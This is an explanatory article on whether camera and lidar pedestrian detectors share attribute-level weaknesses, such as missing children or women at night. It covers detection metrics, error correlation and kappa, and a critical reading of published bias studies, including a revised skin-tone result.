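# Do different pedestrian detectors share the same weaknesses?

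## What is a pedestrian detector, and what is an attribute-level weakness?

A pedestrian detector is a trained model that marks each person in a sensor reading, such as a camera image, with a box and a confidence score. Emergency braking systems and automated vehicles rely on such models to find the people around them. Every detector misses some people, and it can miss certain kinds of people more often than others, such as children or people half hidden by a parked car. Engineers may add a second detector as a safeguard. How much it helps depends on whether it finds the people the first one tends to miss, which a different design does not guarantee.

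Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h along a row of parked vans. It has two pedestrian detectors, one that uses camera images and one that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Ahead, a child waits to cross, and the bonnet of the last van hides the lower half of the child's body. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, calculated that automatic emergency braking at this speed needs about 22 metres, measured from the rear axle, if the road is slippery and processing takes 0.4 seconds. If the camera detector misses the child at that distance, the lidar detector may still trigger the brakes, unless it misses the child too.

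### From an image to scored boxes

Most camera detectors work in four steps, described in *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022). First, a backbone network, usually borrowed from image classification, converts the pixels into feature maps, which are coarser grids of numbers that encode visual patterns. Second, the detector proposes candidate regions that might contain an object. Third, one component shifts and resizes each candidate to fit the object more tightly, while another scores it for each category, including "person". The detector discards candidates that score below a fixed value, the confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same person, so the last step, non-maximum suppression, deletes any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. The detector can miss a person at any of the last three steps.

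For the child behind the van, the third step might produce a cluster of boxes around the head and shoulders, with a top score of 0.4. The car would then detect the child at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5, even though the model and the image are the same.

### When a box counts as a hit

Researchers measure how often a detector fails by comparing its boxes with boxes that human annotators have drawn around the real people. They usually score the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of at least 0.5 normally counts as a hit. For example, if the annotated box around the child is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a predicted box of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far to the left shares 3,000 pixels with it. Together the two boxes cover 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box were 15 pixels too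 far to the left, the IoU would be about 0.45 and the child would count as missed, even though most of the predicted box would still be inside the annotated one.

This rule works less well for half-hidden people. In CityPersons, a widely used set of street images, the annotated box covers the whole body, including the hidden part. If only the upper half of a pedestrian is visible, a predicted box that fits that half perfectly has an IoU of exactly 0.5. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) requires more than 0.5 and would count this pedestrian as missed, whereas *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) accepts 0.5 or more and would count a detection. Exact ties are rare, but the IoU for a half-hidden pedestrian is much more likely to fall near the threshold than the IoU for a fully visible one. Some apparent failures to detect pedestrians under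 occlusion (the hiding of part of a pedestrian by an object, another person or the pedestrian's own body) may therefore be errors in drawing the box.

Each person can match only one box, and any further box on the same person counts as a false positive, that is, a false alarm. A real person without a matching box is a miss, or false negative. The miss rate of a group is then

miss rate = misses / (hits + misses),

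the share of real pedestrians in the group whom the detector fails to find.

This figure means little without its confidence threshold. As *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) explains, a lower threshold lets more boxes through, which can reduce misses but add false positives. Missing a pedestrian is more dangerous than a false positive, as *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) notes in choosing its measures. But the threshold can't be set to zero, because a car that keeps braking for false positives is unusable. A score of 0.5 can also mean different things in two models, which is one reason researchers often plot the miss rate against the number of false positives per image. Average precision (AP) avoids the choice of threshold by summarizing, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well a detector finds and labels one category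 across all thresholds. It is convenient for ranking models, but a single AP for "pedestrian" doesn't show which pedestrians the model misses.

Who is included in the group also matters. Feifel and colleagues object that researchers mostly score detectors on a "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, which includes only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. The child behind the van is only half visible and would be excluded, so a detector could miss every such child without lowering its headline score.

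### How the main designs work

A one-stage detector predicts boxes and categories in one pass over the image. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and used each cell to detect any object whose centre fell inside it. Each cell predicted two boxes, with a confidence score for each, and one set of category probabilities, giving 98 boxes in total. Later one-stage detectors evaluate far more boxes. Miller and colleagues count 163,206 template boxes, or anchors, for RetinaNet on an image of 640 by 480 pixels, nearly all of which are discarded in later steps.

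Two-stage detectors narrow down the candidates earlier. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a design in which a small network slides over the feature map and gives each of nine anchors at every position, in three sizes and three proportions, an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the anchor contains an object of any kind. A second network then classifies only the best-scoring regions, 1,000 of them in the version that Miller and colleagues examined, and corrects their edges. The child therefore has to pass both the first filter, which is not specific to people, and the second network's classification.

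*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presented DETR, a transformer detector that uses neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression. DETR still begins with a backbone, but then applies attention, which lets each position in the feature map use information from every other. A fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, gathers information from the result, and the model turns each query into either a box with a category or the output "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each annotated object with exactly one prediction and counts any further prediction for that object as an error, so the model learns to mark each person once.

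These families now overlap. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-stage detector that also learns to give one box per object, so it can skip non-maximum suppression, as DETR does. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer detector that effectively becomes a single-stage detector when a user removes its decoder, the part that processes the queries. Two models from different families may therefore have much in common, and their family names alone are weak evidence that they fail differently.

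A camera records edges, colour and lighting, whereas a lidar records points, each with a three-dimensional position and a reflectance, the strength of the returning pulse. Few of these points fall on a distant person. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) divides the ground into squares 16 centimetres wide and groups the points above each square into a vertical column, or pillar. About 97% of the pillars are empty. A small network summarises the points in each remaining pillar as a list of features, and the method puts these lists back in their places on the ground to form a kind of image seen from above. The rest of the method resembles a one-stage camera detector, except that it predicts boxes in three dimensions. Its pedestrian template is 1.73 metres tall, the height of an adult, but training matches templates to people by their outline on the ground and leaves the model to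 predict their height, so being short does not by itself rule out a child.

Other lidar detectors work on the raw points or on voxels, which are small cubes of space. *3DPillars* (2025) notes that voxels preserve vertical structure that pillars flatten. According to *PALIN* (2026), detectors that rely only on geometry remain vulnerable to sparse points at long range, occlusion and the lack of appearance cues. Occlusion directly affects detection of the child, because a laser pulse that hits the van never reaches the legs behind it.

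Lidar researchers often use a different rule for hits. In *nuScenes*, a dataset with camera, lidar and radar readings of the same scenes, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. They use distance because a pedestrian's footprint is so small that a slightly misplaced box may not overlap the true one at all. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) argues that matching by distance also separates finding an object from measuring its exact extent, which sparse lidar data often cannot support. However, the rule makes lidar detectors harder to compare with camera detectors. Under a 2-metre limit, a lidar box whose centre lies 1.5 metres from the child is a hit, while a camera box with an IoU of 0.45 is a miss. Researchers need one definition of a miss that covers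 both detectors before they can claim that both missed the same child.

### Attributes, slices and gaps

An attribute is a describable property of a pedestrian or of how the pedestrian appears, such as age, pose, clothing colour or occlusion. A slice is all the pedestrians in a dataset who share an attribute value or a combination of values, such as children, or children who are at least half hidden. The attribute gap is a group's miss rate minus its comparison group's miss rate, in percentage points.

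Suppose that a dataset contains 1,000 pedestrians and that a detector, at one fixed threshold, misses 120 of them. The numbers are invented.

| Slice | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Children | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Children less than half hidden | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Children at least half hidden | 20 | 14 | 70% |

The overall miss rate of 12% is close to the rate for adults because nearly everyone in the dataset is an adult. The attribute gap for children is 30 minus 10, or +20 points. An attribute-level weakness is a gap like this that is too large to be explained by chance. Chance affects small slices most. Among the 20 children in the last row, for example, one more miss would raise the miss rate by five points.

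A gap in the table shows which people the detector misses more often, but finding the cause takes further work. The detector does 50 points worse on the children in the last row than on other children, so if children are hidden more often than adults, occlusion may account for part of the age gap. Body size could also contribute.

Research papers usually call the attribute gap the equal opportunity difference, but its sign varies between papers. Khoshkdahan and colleagues subtract miss rates, as we do here, and would report +20 points for the children in the table. Li and colleagues subtract detection rates, 70% minus 90%, and would report −20 points for the same detector. Both versions cover only misses, because a false alarm contains no person and so has no age or pose that could place it in a slice.

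### Why fit two detectors, and why the overlap matters

In *All You Need for Object Detection*, a survey of detection in automated vehicles, Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) write that such vehicles need several layers of safety mechanisms and fail-safe redundancy. Using different sensors is an obvious way to provide both. Caesar and colleagues observe that cameras, lidar and radar fail in different ways under difficult conditions, and they cite work for the claim that such sensors are both complementary and redundant. Lidar complements a camera when it accurately measures the distance to a person the camera has recognised, and the two are redundant when either could have detected the person alone.

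Only the second arrangement protects the child if one detector fails, and not every car with two sensors has it. Designers can merge camera and lidar data before detection, but then a single model produces the boxes, and a single error can make the car miss the child. Redundancy here requires separate perception channels, each a sensor with its own detector, that can report a pedestrian independently. The car must also respond when only one channel reports something, which means it also responds to false alarms from either one.

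Suppose the car has a second detector with the same miss rates as the first, 10% for adults and 30% for children. A joint miss is a pedestrian whom every channel fails to detect. If the two detectors' misses were unrelated within each age group, the expected joint misses would be 1% of the 900 adults and 9% of the 100 children, or nine of each. The second detector would cut the total missed from 120 to 18. Even in this favourable case, children would make up half of the joint misses despite being a tenth of the pedestrians, and a child would be nine times as likely as an adult to be missed, up from three times with one detector.

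At the other extreme, both detectors miss exactly the same people. There are then 120 joint misses, including 30 children, and the second detector adds only cost and possibly false alarms. Every miss rate and attribute gap is the same in both cases. The cases differ in error correlation, the degree to which the two detectors miss the same people, which can't be read from tables that report each detector separately.

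## When do two detectors count as sharing a weakness?

Saying that two detectors are both weak on children can mean any of four things. Both may miss children more often than adults. The difference between their miss rates for children and adults may be about the same size. Groups of pedestrians may rank in the same order for both detectors, from least often missed to most often missed. Or both detectors may miss the same individual children, which doesn't follow from any of the other three.

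The table uses invented numbers to show why. Detectors A and B are tested on the same 1,000 pedestrians and miss the same number in every slice.

| Slice | Pedestrians | Misses per detector | Fewest possible joint misses | Joint misses if unrelated within the slice | Most possible joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in full view | 800 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Adults at least half hidden | 100 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
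| Children | 100 | 40 | 0 | 16 | 40 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 22 | 100 |

Both detectors' miss rates are 15 points higher for half-hidden adults and 35 points higher for children than for adults in full view. These gaps match in direction, size and ranking, but the detectors may still miss different children. Out of 100 children, A could miss 40 and B a different 40, so each child would be found by at least one detector. They could also miss the same 40. If their misses among children were unrelated, B would on average miss 40% of the 40 children A misses, so both would miss 16.

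Two detectors can also miss the same people without showing a gap between labelled groups. Suppose A and B both miss the same 100 people because of cluttered backgrounds, which nobody has labelled, and they miss children and adults at the same rate. Neither detector would have an age gap, but B would find none of the people A missed.

Published studies measure different kinds of sharing. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) calculates how strongly each pedestrian attribute correlates with each camera or lidar detector's hits and misses. Two detectors with similar correlations have trouble with similar attributes, but they may miss different people. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead records each object on which two detectors disagree and uses the object's attributes to explain the disagreement.

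Whether two detectors share a weakness also depends on whether errors are counted per image or per object. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) give the example of an image with a person, a bike and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bike and neither finds the dog. Older measures, designed for classifiers, would count the whole image as a failure for both detectors, although the dog is their only shared error. They point out that no voting rule can recover an object that every detector has missed.

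### Error correlation and error consistency

To measure the overlap, researchers can write down a 1 for each pedestrian whom a detector misses and a 0 for each one it finds, then correlate the two detectors' columns. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) do this for the failures of image classifiers in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* The result is the error correlation, which statisticians call the phi coefficient when both columns contain only zeros and ones:

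φ = (p_AB − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A × (1 − p_A) × p_B × (1 − p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the two miss rates, and p_AB is the share of people whom both detectors miss. The numerator is p_AB minus the value expected if the two detectors' misses were independent.

Each detector in the table misses 10% of all pedestrians, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 1% of pedestrians, or 10 people. The formula's denominator is 0.09. With 10 joint misses, φ is 0. With 50 it is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.44, and with 100 it is 1. With no joint misses, φ is only −0.11, because two detectors that each find 90% of people must agree about most of them.

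If the misses are unrelated within each slice, which is called conditional independence, there are 22 joint misses and φ is 0.13. The misses still correlate across the whole dataset because both detectors do worse on children and half-hidden adults. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript*, warn that pooling distinct groups can create a correlation that exists in none of them. The pooled figure still matters for road safety, because both detectors missed 12 more real people than the 10 expected under overall independence. Comparing it with the correlation within each slice helps explain the overlap. If A and B had 50 joint misses, the labelled attributes would account for 12 of the 40 above independence, and the other 28 would need another explanation, such as distance or background.

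Holding one measure of difficulty constant may not remove the correlation between errors. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain a pair of classifiers was about them. In the most uncertain group, the error correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45, depending on the images and the networks, and statistical tests still rejected independence. The networks were small and classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs, so these figures don't apply to pedestrian detectors.

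A related measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced in *Beyond accuracy* to compare image classifiers with one another and with humans. It starts from the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong. That share is misleading by itself, because accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Two detectors that each find 90% of pedestrians would agree by chance on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Error consistency corrects for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

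κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 50 joint misses, A and B agree on those 50 people and on the 850 whom both find, so their observed agreement is 90%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, the same as φ. The two measures are always equal when the detectors have the same miss rate. In that case, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, kappa would be 0.44 if B copied A's outcome for 44% of people and behaved independently, with the same miss rate, for the rest.

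φ and kappa are harder to interpret when the detectors' miss rates differ. Suppose A misses 50 of 1,000 people and B misses 200, including all of A's 50. B is useless as a backup because it detects none of the people A misses, yet φ is only 0.46 and kappa 0.35. Klein and colleagues show that kappa can never be high when two models differ greatly in accuracy, so correcting for chance doesn't make it fully independent of accuracy. It therefore helps to also report the share of each detector's misses that the other repeats. Here, B repeats 100% of A's misses, and A repeats 25% of B's.

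Geirhos and colleagues preferred kappa because earlier work had found ordinary correlation unsuitable as a measure of agreement. For redundancy, φ has a practical advantage because it gives the joint miss rate directly when combined with each detector's own miss rate.

Both measures can reveal similarities that are not apparent from the models' names. On line drawings, the highest error consistency that Geirhos and colleagues observed was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. These image classifiers come from different families and have 121 and 18 layers, respectively. The comparison used only 160 images and did not involve detection, but it shows that models with very different designs can share most of their errors.

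### Absolute gaps and ratios

Which detector has the larger weakness can depend on whether miss rates are compared by difference or by ratio. In tests by Li and colleagues, the one-stage detector YOLOX missed 12.64% of adults and 42.47% of children, while the two-stage Faster R-CNN missed 5.24% and 26.06%. The gap between children and adults is larger for YOLOX, at 29.8 percentage points against 20.8. But the ratio is larger for Faster R-CNN, which missed children 5.0 times as often as adults, compared with 3.4 times for YOLOX.

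The gap is the number of additional misses per 100 children. The ratio measures how unevenly misses fall between children and adults, regardless of how many there are. If a detector halved all its miss rates, its gap would halve but its ratio would stay the same. A ratio of detection rates behaves differently from both, and it makes YOLOX look worse again, because YOLOX found children 66% as often as adults and Faster R-CNN found them 78% as often.

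High miss rates also limit both measures. A detector that misses 60% of adults can't have a gap above 40 points or a miss-rate ratio above 1.67, even if it misses every child. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also report Cohen's h, which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. For the age figures above, Cohen's h is 0.69 for YOLOX and 0.61 for Faster R-CNN. Because two gaps that are similar on one measure may be far apart on another, the safest practice is to publish both groups' miss rates.

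### What a fair comparison needs

Both detectors must process the same images. Otherwise, one may have a larger gap only because its test set contained smaller or more heavily hidden children, and nobody can count the pedestrians that both detectors miss. A camera detector and a lidar detector need readings of the same scene at the same moment and a common definition of a miss.

The thresholds also need to be set so that the detectors have similar overall miss rates, because the same threshold can produce very different ones. In the study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, overall miss rates at a threshold of 0.25 ranged from 5.63% for Cascade R-CNN to 41.87% for MGAN, a detector built specifically for pedestrians. At that threshold, the gap between people whose legs were straight and close together and people whose legs were bent or apart was +10.5 points for MGAN but only +2.9 for F2DNet, another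 pedestrian detector, which missed 11.42% of people overall. When F2DNet's threshold was raised to 0.75, its overall miss rate rose to 39.50%, close to MGAN's at 0.25, and its gap grew to +10.8 points, almost the same as MGAN's.

Changing the threshold can even reverse the gap between two groups' miss rates. At a threshold of 0, YOLOv12-X missed people seen from the side slightly less often than people seen from the front (−0.3 points), but at 0.75 it missed them more often (+3.4 points). It is fairer to set each detector's threshold separately so that both produce the same number of false positives per image. Researchers who mainly want to know how the misses are distributed can match the detectors' overall miss rates instead.

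Training data can also change a gap even when the detector's design stays the same. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested YOLOv12-S as a general object detector and again after further training on CityPersons. At a threshold of 0.75, this training reduced the leg-position gap from +12.6 to +6.8 points, although the overall miss rate fell only from 62% to 57%.

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to classify handwritten letters. The correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71 when they learned from the same images and 0.57 to 0.58 when they learned from separate sets. Adding a layer to one network made almost no difference. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same data, also had a correlation of 0.71. The natural benchmark for a pair of different designs is therefore the correlation between two training runs of one design, which can be well below 1.

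Li and colleagues used already trained models from four sources, so they can't separate the effect of design from the effect of training. This limitation matters less to a manufacturer choosing between two finished detectors, because it should compare them as they are.

Finally, a claim that two gaps differ requires a test of the difference itself. Researchers often test each detector's gap against zero, find it significant for detector A but not for detector B, and conclude that only A has the weakness. Gelman (2005) explains this error with an example in a blog post, *the difference*. Applied to attribute gaps, suppose A's gap is 25 points and B's is 10, each with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of 10. A's gap is clearly significant and B's is not, but the difference between them is 15 points with a standard error of 14, and chance could easily produce a difference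 that large.

It would be easy to make this mistake with the skin-tone results from Li and colleagues. YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN both missed light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people, by 1.4 and 2.2 points, but only the second gap was significant. With 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people in the sample, the gaps have standard errors of about 0.8 and 0.7 points. The two gaps differ by only 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 if the estimates are independent.

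The two detectors' gaps probably aren't independent, because both detectors processed the same people. Bootstrapping can account for this. The analyst randomly resamples the test data, allowing repeats, recalculates both gaps and their difference, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Drawing whole images is better than drawing individual pedestrians, because ten people in one dark image are not ten independent tests. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe the general error of treating related observations as independent, which leads researchers to overstate their certainty.

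A non-significant difference between two detectors' gaps doesn't prove that they share a weakness. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*, a nutrition research review, notes that tests of differences between subgroups often have too little data to detect them. The gaps can be called similar only if the confidence interval for their difference excludes any difference large enough to matter on the road.

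Measuring error correlation also requires large samples. Klein and colleagues recommend measuring error consistency with at least 1,000 cases per model and an accuracy near 75%, and certainly no higher than 90%. In their simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. By comparison, Li and colleagues could label only 591 children across four datasets, including 68 in the night-time set from EuroCity Persons.

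## Do one-stage and two-stage detectors miss the same groups of people?

Li and colleagues ran eight detectors, including both one-stage and two-stage models, on the same labelled pedestrians. All eight missed children much more often than adults. The gaps for gender and skin tone were smaller, and the skin-tone result changed direction between the first preprint, in 2023, and the later text.

### Eight detectors and four sets of images

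Li and colleagues tested eight ready-made models, five with one stage and three with two. The study contrasts general object detectors, which also find cars and traffic lights, with detectors that specialise in pedestrians. The four general detectors are the one-stage YOLOX and RetinaNet and the two-stage Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN. Cascade R-CNN refines its boxes over several rounds. Three of the four specialised detectors have one stage. ALFNet corrects its template boxes in steps, CSP locates the centre of each person and estimates the person's size, and PRNet targets people under occlusion. The fourth, MGAN, also targets people under occlusion, but it extends Faster R-CNN and so has two stages.

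The 8,311 images come from CityPersons (1,525, by day), EuroCity Persons (2,427 by day and 2,126 at night) and BDD100K, a set of American driving scenes (2,233, day and night). Two annotators independently labelled age and gender, and a third person settled their disagreements. The two annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.80 and 0.93 depending on the dataset and attribute. They produced 20,115 age labels and 16,070 gender labels, and BDD100K already had 3,513 skin-tone labels. They labelled only people within the "reasonable" limits on height and occlusion, because they couldn't judge others reliably. All the gaps below therefore concern people who should be fairly easy to detect.

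### Children

The table gives the miss rates over all four datasets.

| Detector | Design | Adults missed | Children missed | Age gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | general, one-stage | 12.64% | 42.47% | +29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | general, one-stage | 14.36% | 44.33% | +30.0 | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | general, two-stage | 5.24% | 26.06% | +20.8 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | general, two-stage | 5.12% | 26.57% | +21.4 | 5.2 |
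| ALFNet | pedestrian, one-stage | 36.62% | 53.47% | +16.9 | 1.5 |
| CSP | pedestrian, one-stage | 37.74% | 50.42% | +12.7 | 1.3 |
| MGAN | pedestrian, two-stage | 33.58% | 46.53% | +13.0 | 1.4 |
| PRNet | pedestrian, one-stage | 44.69% | 61.25% | +16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average | | 23.75% | 43.89% | +20.14 | 1.8 |

The detectors missed children at a higher rate than adults in all 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30. The two nonsignificant results are weak evidence of an exception, since one dataset contains only 68 children.

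Among the general detectors, the age gap is about 30 points for the one-stage pair and about 21 for the two-stage pair. YOLOX missed 251 of the 591 children and RetinaNet missed 262, while Faster R-CNN missed 154 and Cascade R-CNN missed 157. The backbone can't explain why RetinaNet did worse than the two-stage detectors, because all three use the same one. Chance is also unlikely to explain the nine-point difference between the gaps of YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, which would have a standard error of about 2.7 points if the estimates were independent.

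However, the two detectors had different overall miss rates. YOLOX missed more than twice as many adults as Faster R-CNN, and a detector's age gap usually widens as its threshold rises from a low level. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that a detector's confidence scores for adults and for children each follow a bell curve, with the same spread. Faster R-CNN's two miss rates then imply that the average child scores 0.98 standard deviations below the average adult. If Faster R-CNN's threshold were raised until it missed 12.64% of adults, as YOLOX did, it would miss about 44% of children, close to YOLOX's 42%.

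The corresponding distance between adults and children is 0.95 standard deviations for YOLOX, 0.92 for RetinaNet and 1.01 for Cascade R-CNN. On this reading, the four general detectors share a weakness of nearly the same size, and the two-stage pair missed fewer people of every age. This would also explain why the one-stage detectors have larger gaps and the two-stage detectors have larger ratios. Plotting the miss rate for children against the miss rate for adults at every threshold would test the assumption of bell curves.

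The specialised detectors have smaller gaps, but they missed between a third and nearly half of the adults. The study also understates their gaps by pooling day and night images. About 12% of the children and about 26% of the adults appear in night images, judging from the published miss rates. ALFNet missed 27% of adults by day and 65% at night, so the night images raise its overall miss rate for adults more than its rate for children. The age gap averaged over all eight detectors is 22.45 points by day and 25.48 at night, both larger than the 20.14 points for day and night combined.

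In daylight alone, ALFNet and PRNet have age gaps of 22.9 and 22.1 points, slightly above Faster R-CNN's 20.5 and Cascade R-CNN's 21.1. MGAN has the smallest gap, at 15.6. YOLOX and RetinaNet still have the largest gaps, at 30.0 and 29.2, which grow to 37.1 and 43.0 at night. But the night images contain only 71 children, so each child changes the miss rate for children by 1.4 points. The rain figures are much less reliable still, because they appear to be based on 20 children.

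### Training images and body size

Li and colleagues list where they obtained each model but not which images it was trained on. The general detectors come from the MMDetection toolkit, whose standard models are trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The specialised detectors come from projects whose models were trained mainly on CityPersons.

The skin-tone sample shows how much this difference in training images may matter. It contains only people whose boxes in BDD100K cover at least 10,000 pixels, so they are close to the camera and easy to see. The general detectors missed 3% to 8% of them, while the specialised ones missed 43% to 65%. Unfamiliar images are a more plausible cause than the specialised detectors' design, which was made for pedestrians and should handle large, visible ones. These detectors had learned mostly from European streets filmed with different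 cameras. YOLOX and Faster R-CNN make a cleaner comparison, although their training procedures may also differ.

Older detectors provide a further check on the age gap, because many of them did not use neural networks at all. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, added age and gender labels to a set of urban photographs and compared 33 methods. Most of them fed hand-designed features, such as the directions of edges, into a simple classifier. Children had a higher miss rate with 27 of the 33 methods, including all of the best 24. The average age gap was 4 points over all methods and 7 over the best 24. (The paper prints these as 0.04 and 0.07 "percentage points", but they are fractions.)

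The gap varied with the training images here too. It averaged +4 points for 21 methods trained on INRIA photographs and +10 for six trained on both INRIA and Caltech images. For two methods trained on an extended INRIA set, it was −8, meaning they missed adults more often. These methods also differed in design, so Brandão could not isolate the effect of the training set either.

This study covers 33 methods, but its evidence is limited because only 7% of its 589 pedestrians, or about 41, were children. The average gap of 4 points therefore amounts to fewer than two children. Brandão's significance test (p = 0.043) treats each method as a separate observation, although every method processed the same 41 children. It therefore tests whether the methods tend to do worse on these children, not whether they would do worse on others. The study by Li and colleagues provides much stronger evidence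 on this point because it includes 14 times as many children.

The gap has the same direction in such different methods, which suggests that part of the cause lies outside the detector's design. Brandão proposes that training sets contain too few children, and that children are harder to detect because they are smaller and more often run, sit or bend down. Li and colleagues favour size as the explanation, because they found that children tend to have smaller annotated boxes than adults, and that missed pedestrians tend to have smaller boxes than detected ones.

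This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because missed pedestrians could have small boxes for reasons unrelated to age. A better test would compare children with more distant adults whose boxes are equally tall. If the gap disappeared, the detectors would share a weakness in detecting small figures in general. Children would still be at a disadvantage on the road, since a child 20 metres ahead fills less of the image than an adult at the same distance. But developers would have more reason to improve how detectors handle small figures than to collect pictures of children.

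### Women at night

The second table gives the attribute gaps between women and men and between dark-skinned and light-skinned people. A negative number means the detector missed men or light-skinned people more often.

| Detector | Stages | Women, by day | Women, at night | Dark-skinned people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | one | −0.35 | +4.54 | −1.41 |
| RetinaNet | one | +1.37 | +3.49 | −3.90 |
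| Faster R-CNN | two | −0.07 | +1.66 | −2.62 |
| Cascade R-CNN | two | +0.10 | +0.76 | −2.17 |
| ALFNet | one | −0.13 | +6.14 | +1.43 |
| CSP | one | −0.38 | +5.51 | +3.39 |
| MGAN | two | +0.81 | +0.17 | +1.94 |
| PRNet | one | −0.66 | +4.70 | −0.21 |
| Average | | +0.09 | +3.37 | −0.44 |

Over all images, the average miss rate was 1.19 points higher for women than for men, and the difference was not significant. The average gap was close to zero by day, but at night every detector missed women more often than men. The difference at night was significant for six of the eight detectors, all except Cascade R-CNN and MGAN. The gap also widened as image contrast fell.

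At night, the three two-stage detectors have the smallest gaps between men's and women's miss rates, from 0.17 to 1.66 points, while the gaps for the five one-stage detectors range from 3.49 to 6.14. The study doesn't discuss this pattern, which would occur once in 56 times if the order were random. As with age, lower overall miss rates could explain the small gaps for Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, but not for MGAN, which missed 48% of both men and women at night.

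This would be the study's best sign that the number of stages affects who goes undetected, but it needs a test on new data. The pattern emerged only after the results were known, the two general two-stage detectors are closely related, and a table with this many columns will often contain some pattern by chance. Something other than gender may also explain why women are harder to detect at night. Li and colleagues did not compare men and women at equal distances or in similar clothing, and clothing could matter more in the dark.

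Brandão's results are compatible with a small daytime gap. Of the 33 older methods, 24 missed women more often than men, but the average difference was 1 point and not significant (p = 0.27).

### Skin tone, before and after the revision

The general detectors all missed light-skinned people slightly more often than dark-skinned people, and the difference was significant for all of them except YOLOX. ALFNet, CSP and MGAN missed dark-skinned people more often, but not significantly, and PRNet's gap was almost zero. This split follows the division between general and specialised detectors, which were also trained on different images, rather than the number of stages. MGAN extends Faster R-CNN, yet its gap (the miss rate for dark-skinned people minus the rate for light-skinned people) is 4.6 points higher, with a standard error of about 2.2 if the estimates are independent.

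The study first became known for a very different result. According to the title of its 2023 preprint, dark-skinned people were at more risk on the street. The King's College London press release *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned people. It attributed the difference mainly to training images that show more light-skinned people, and said the bias grew in poor light.

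The change came mostly from two one-stage detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, in the table for dry weather. In the earlier version of the table, YOLOX missed 33.68% of dark-skinned people and RetinaNet missed 33.16%. In the later version, the figures are 3.47% and 3.81%. Their miss rates for light-skinned people fell by only about two points, and the skin-tone gap for the other six detectors moved by less than one point. YOLOX and RetinaNet had contributed 6.4 of the 7.4 points in the earlier average gap, so the claim about dark-skinned people rested almost entirely on them. The earlier text specifically described one-stage detectors as discriminating against dark-skinned people, which, if correct, would have been a striking example of a weakness that depends on design.

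The tables don't give the reason for the change. Other results also changed, including YOLOX's miss rate for adults in dry weather, which fell from 28.30% to 10.45%. Because the other six detectors' skin-tone gaps barely changed, an error in running or scoring these two models seems more likely than a real weakness that later disappeared. The revised night figures also contradict the press release, because the average miss rate was 3.16 points higher for light-skinned people. At night, YOLOX missed 7.06% of light-skinned people and 2.52% of dark-skinned people (3 of 119).

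The first result still circulates, though. Two years after publication, the press release carried no correction. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) cite the study in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* for the claim that older detectors are more likely to miss people with darker skin. King's College London quotes Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, as being "quite sure" that manufacturers have the same problems, because they usually build on the same open-source systems. Li and colleagues didn't test any manufacturer's detector, so this is an inference even for age, where the result is strong.

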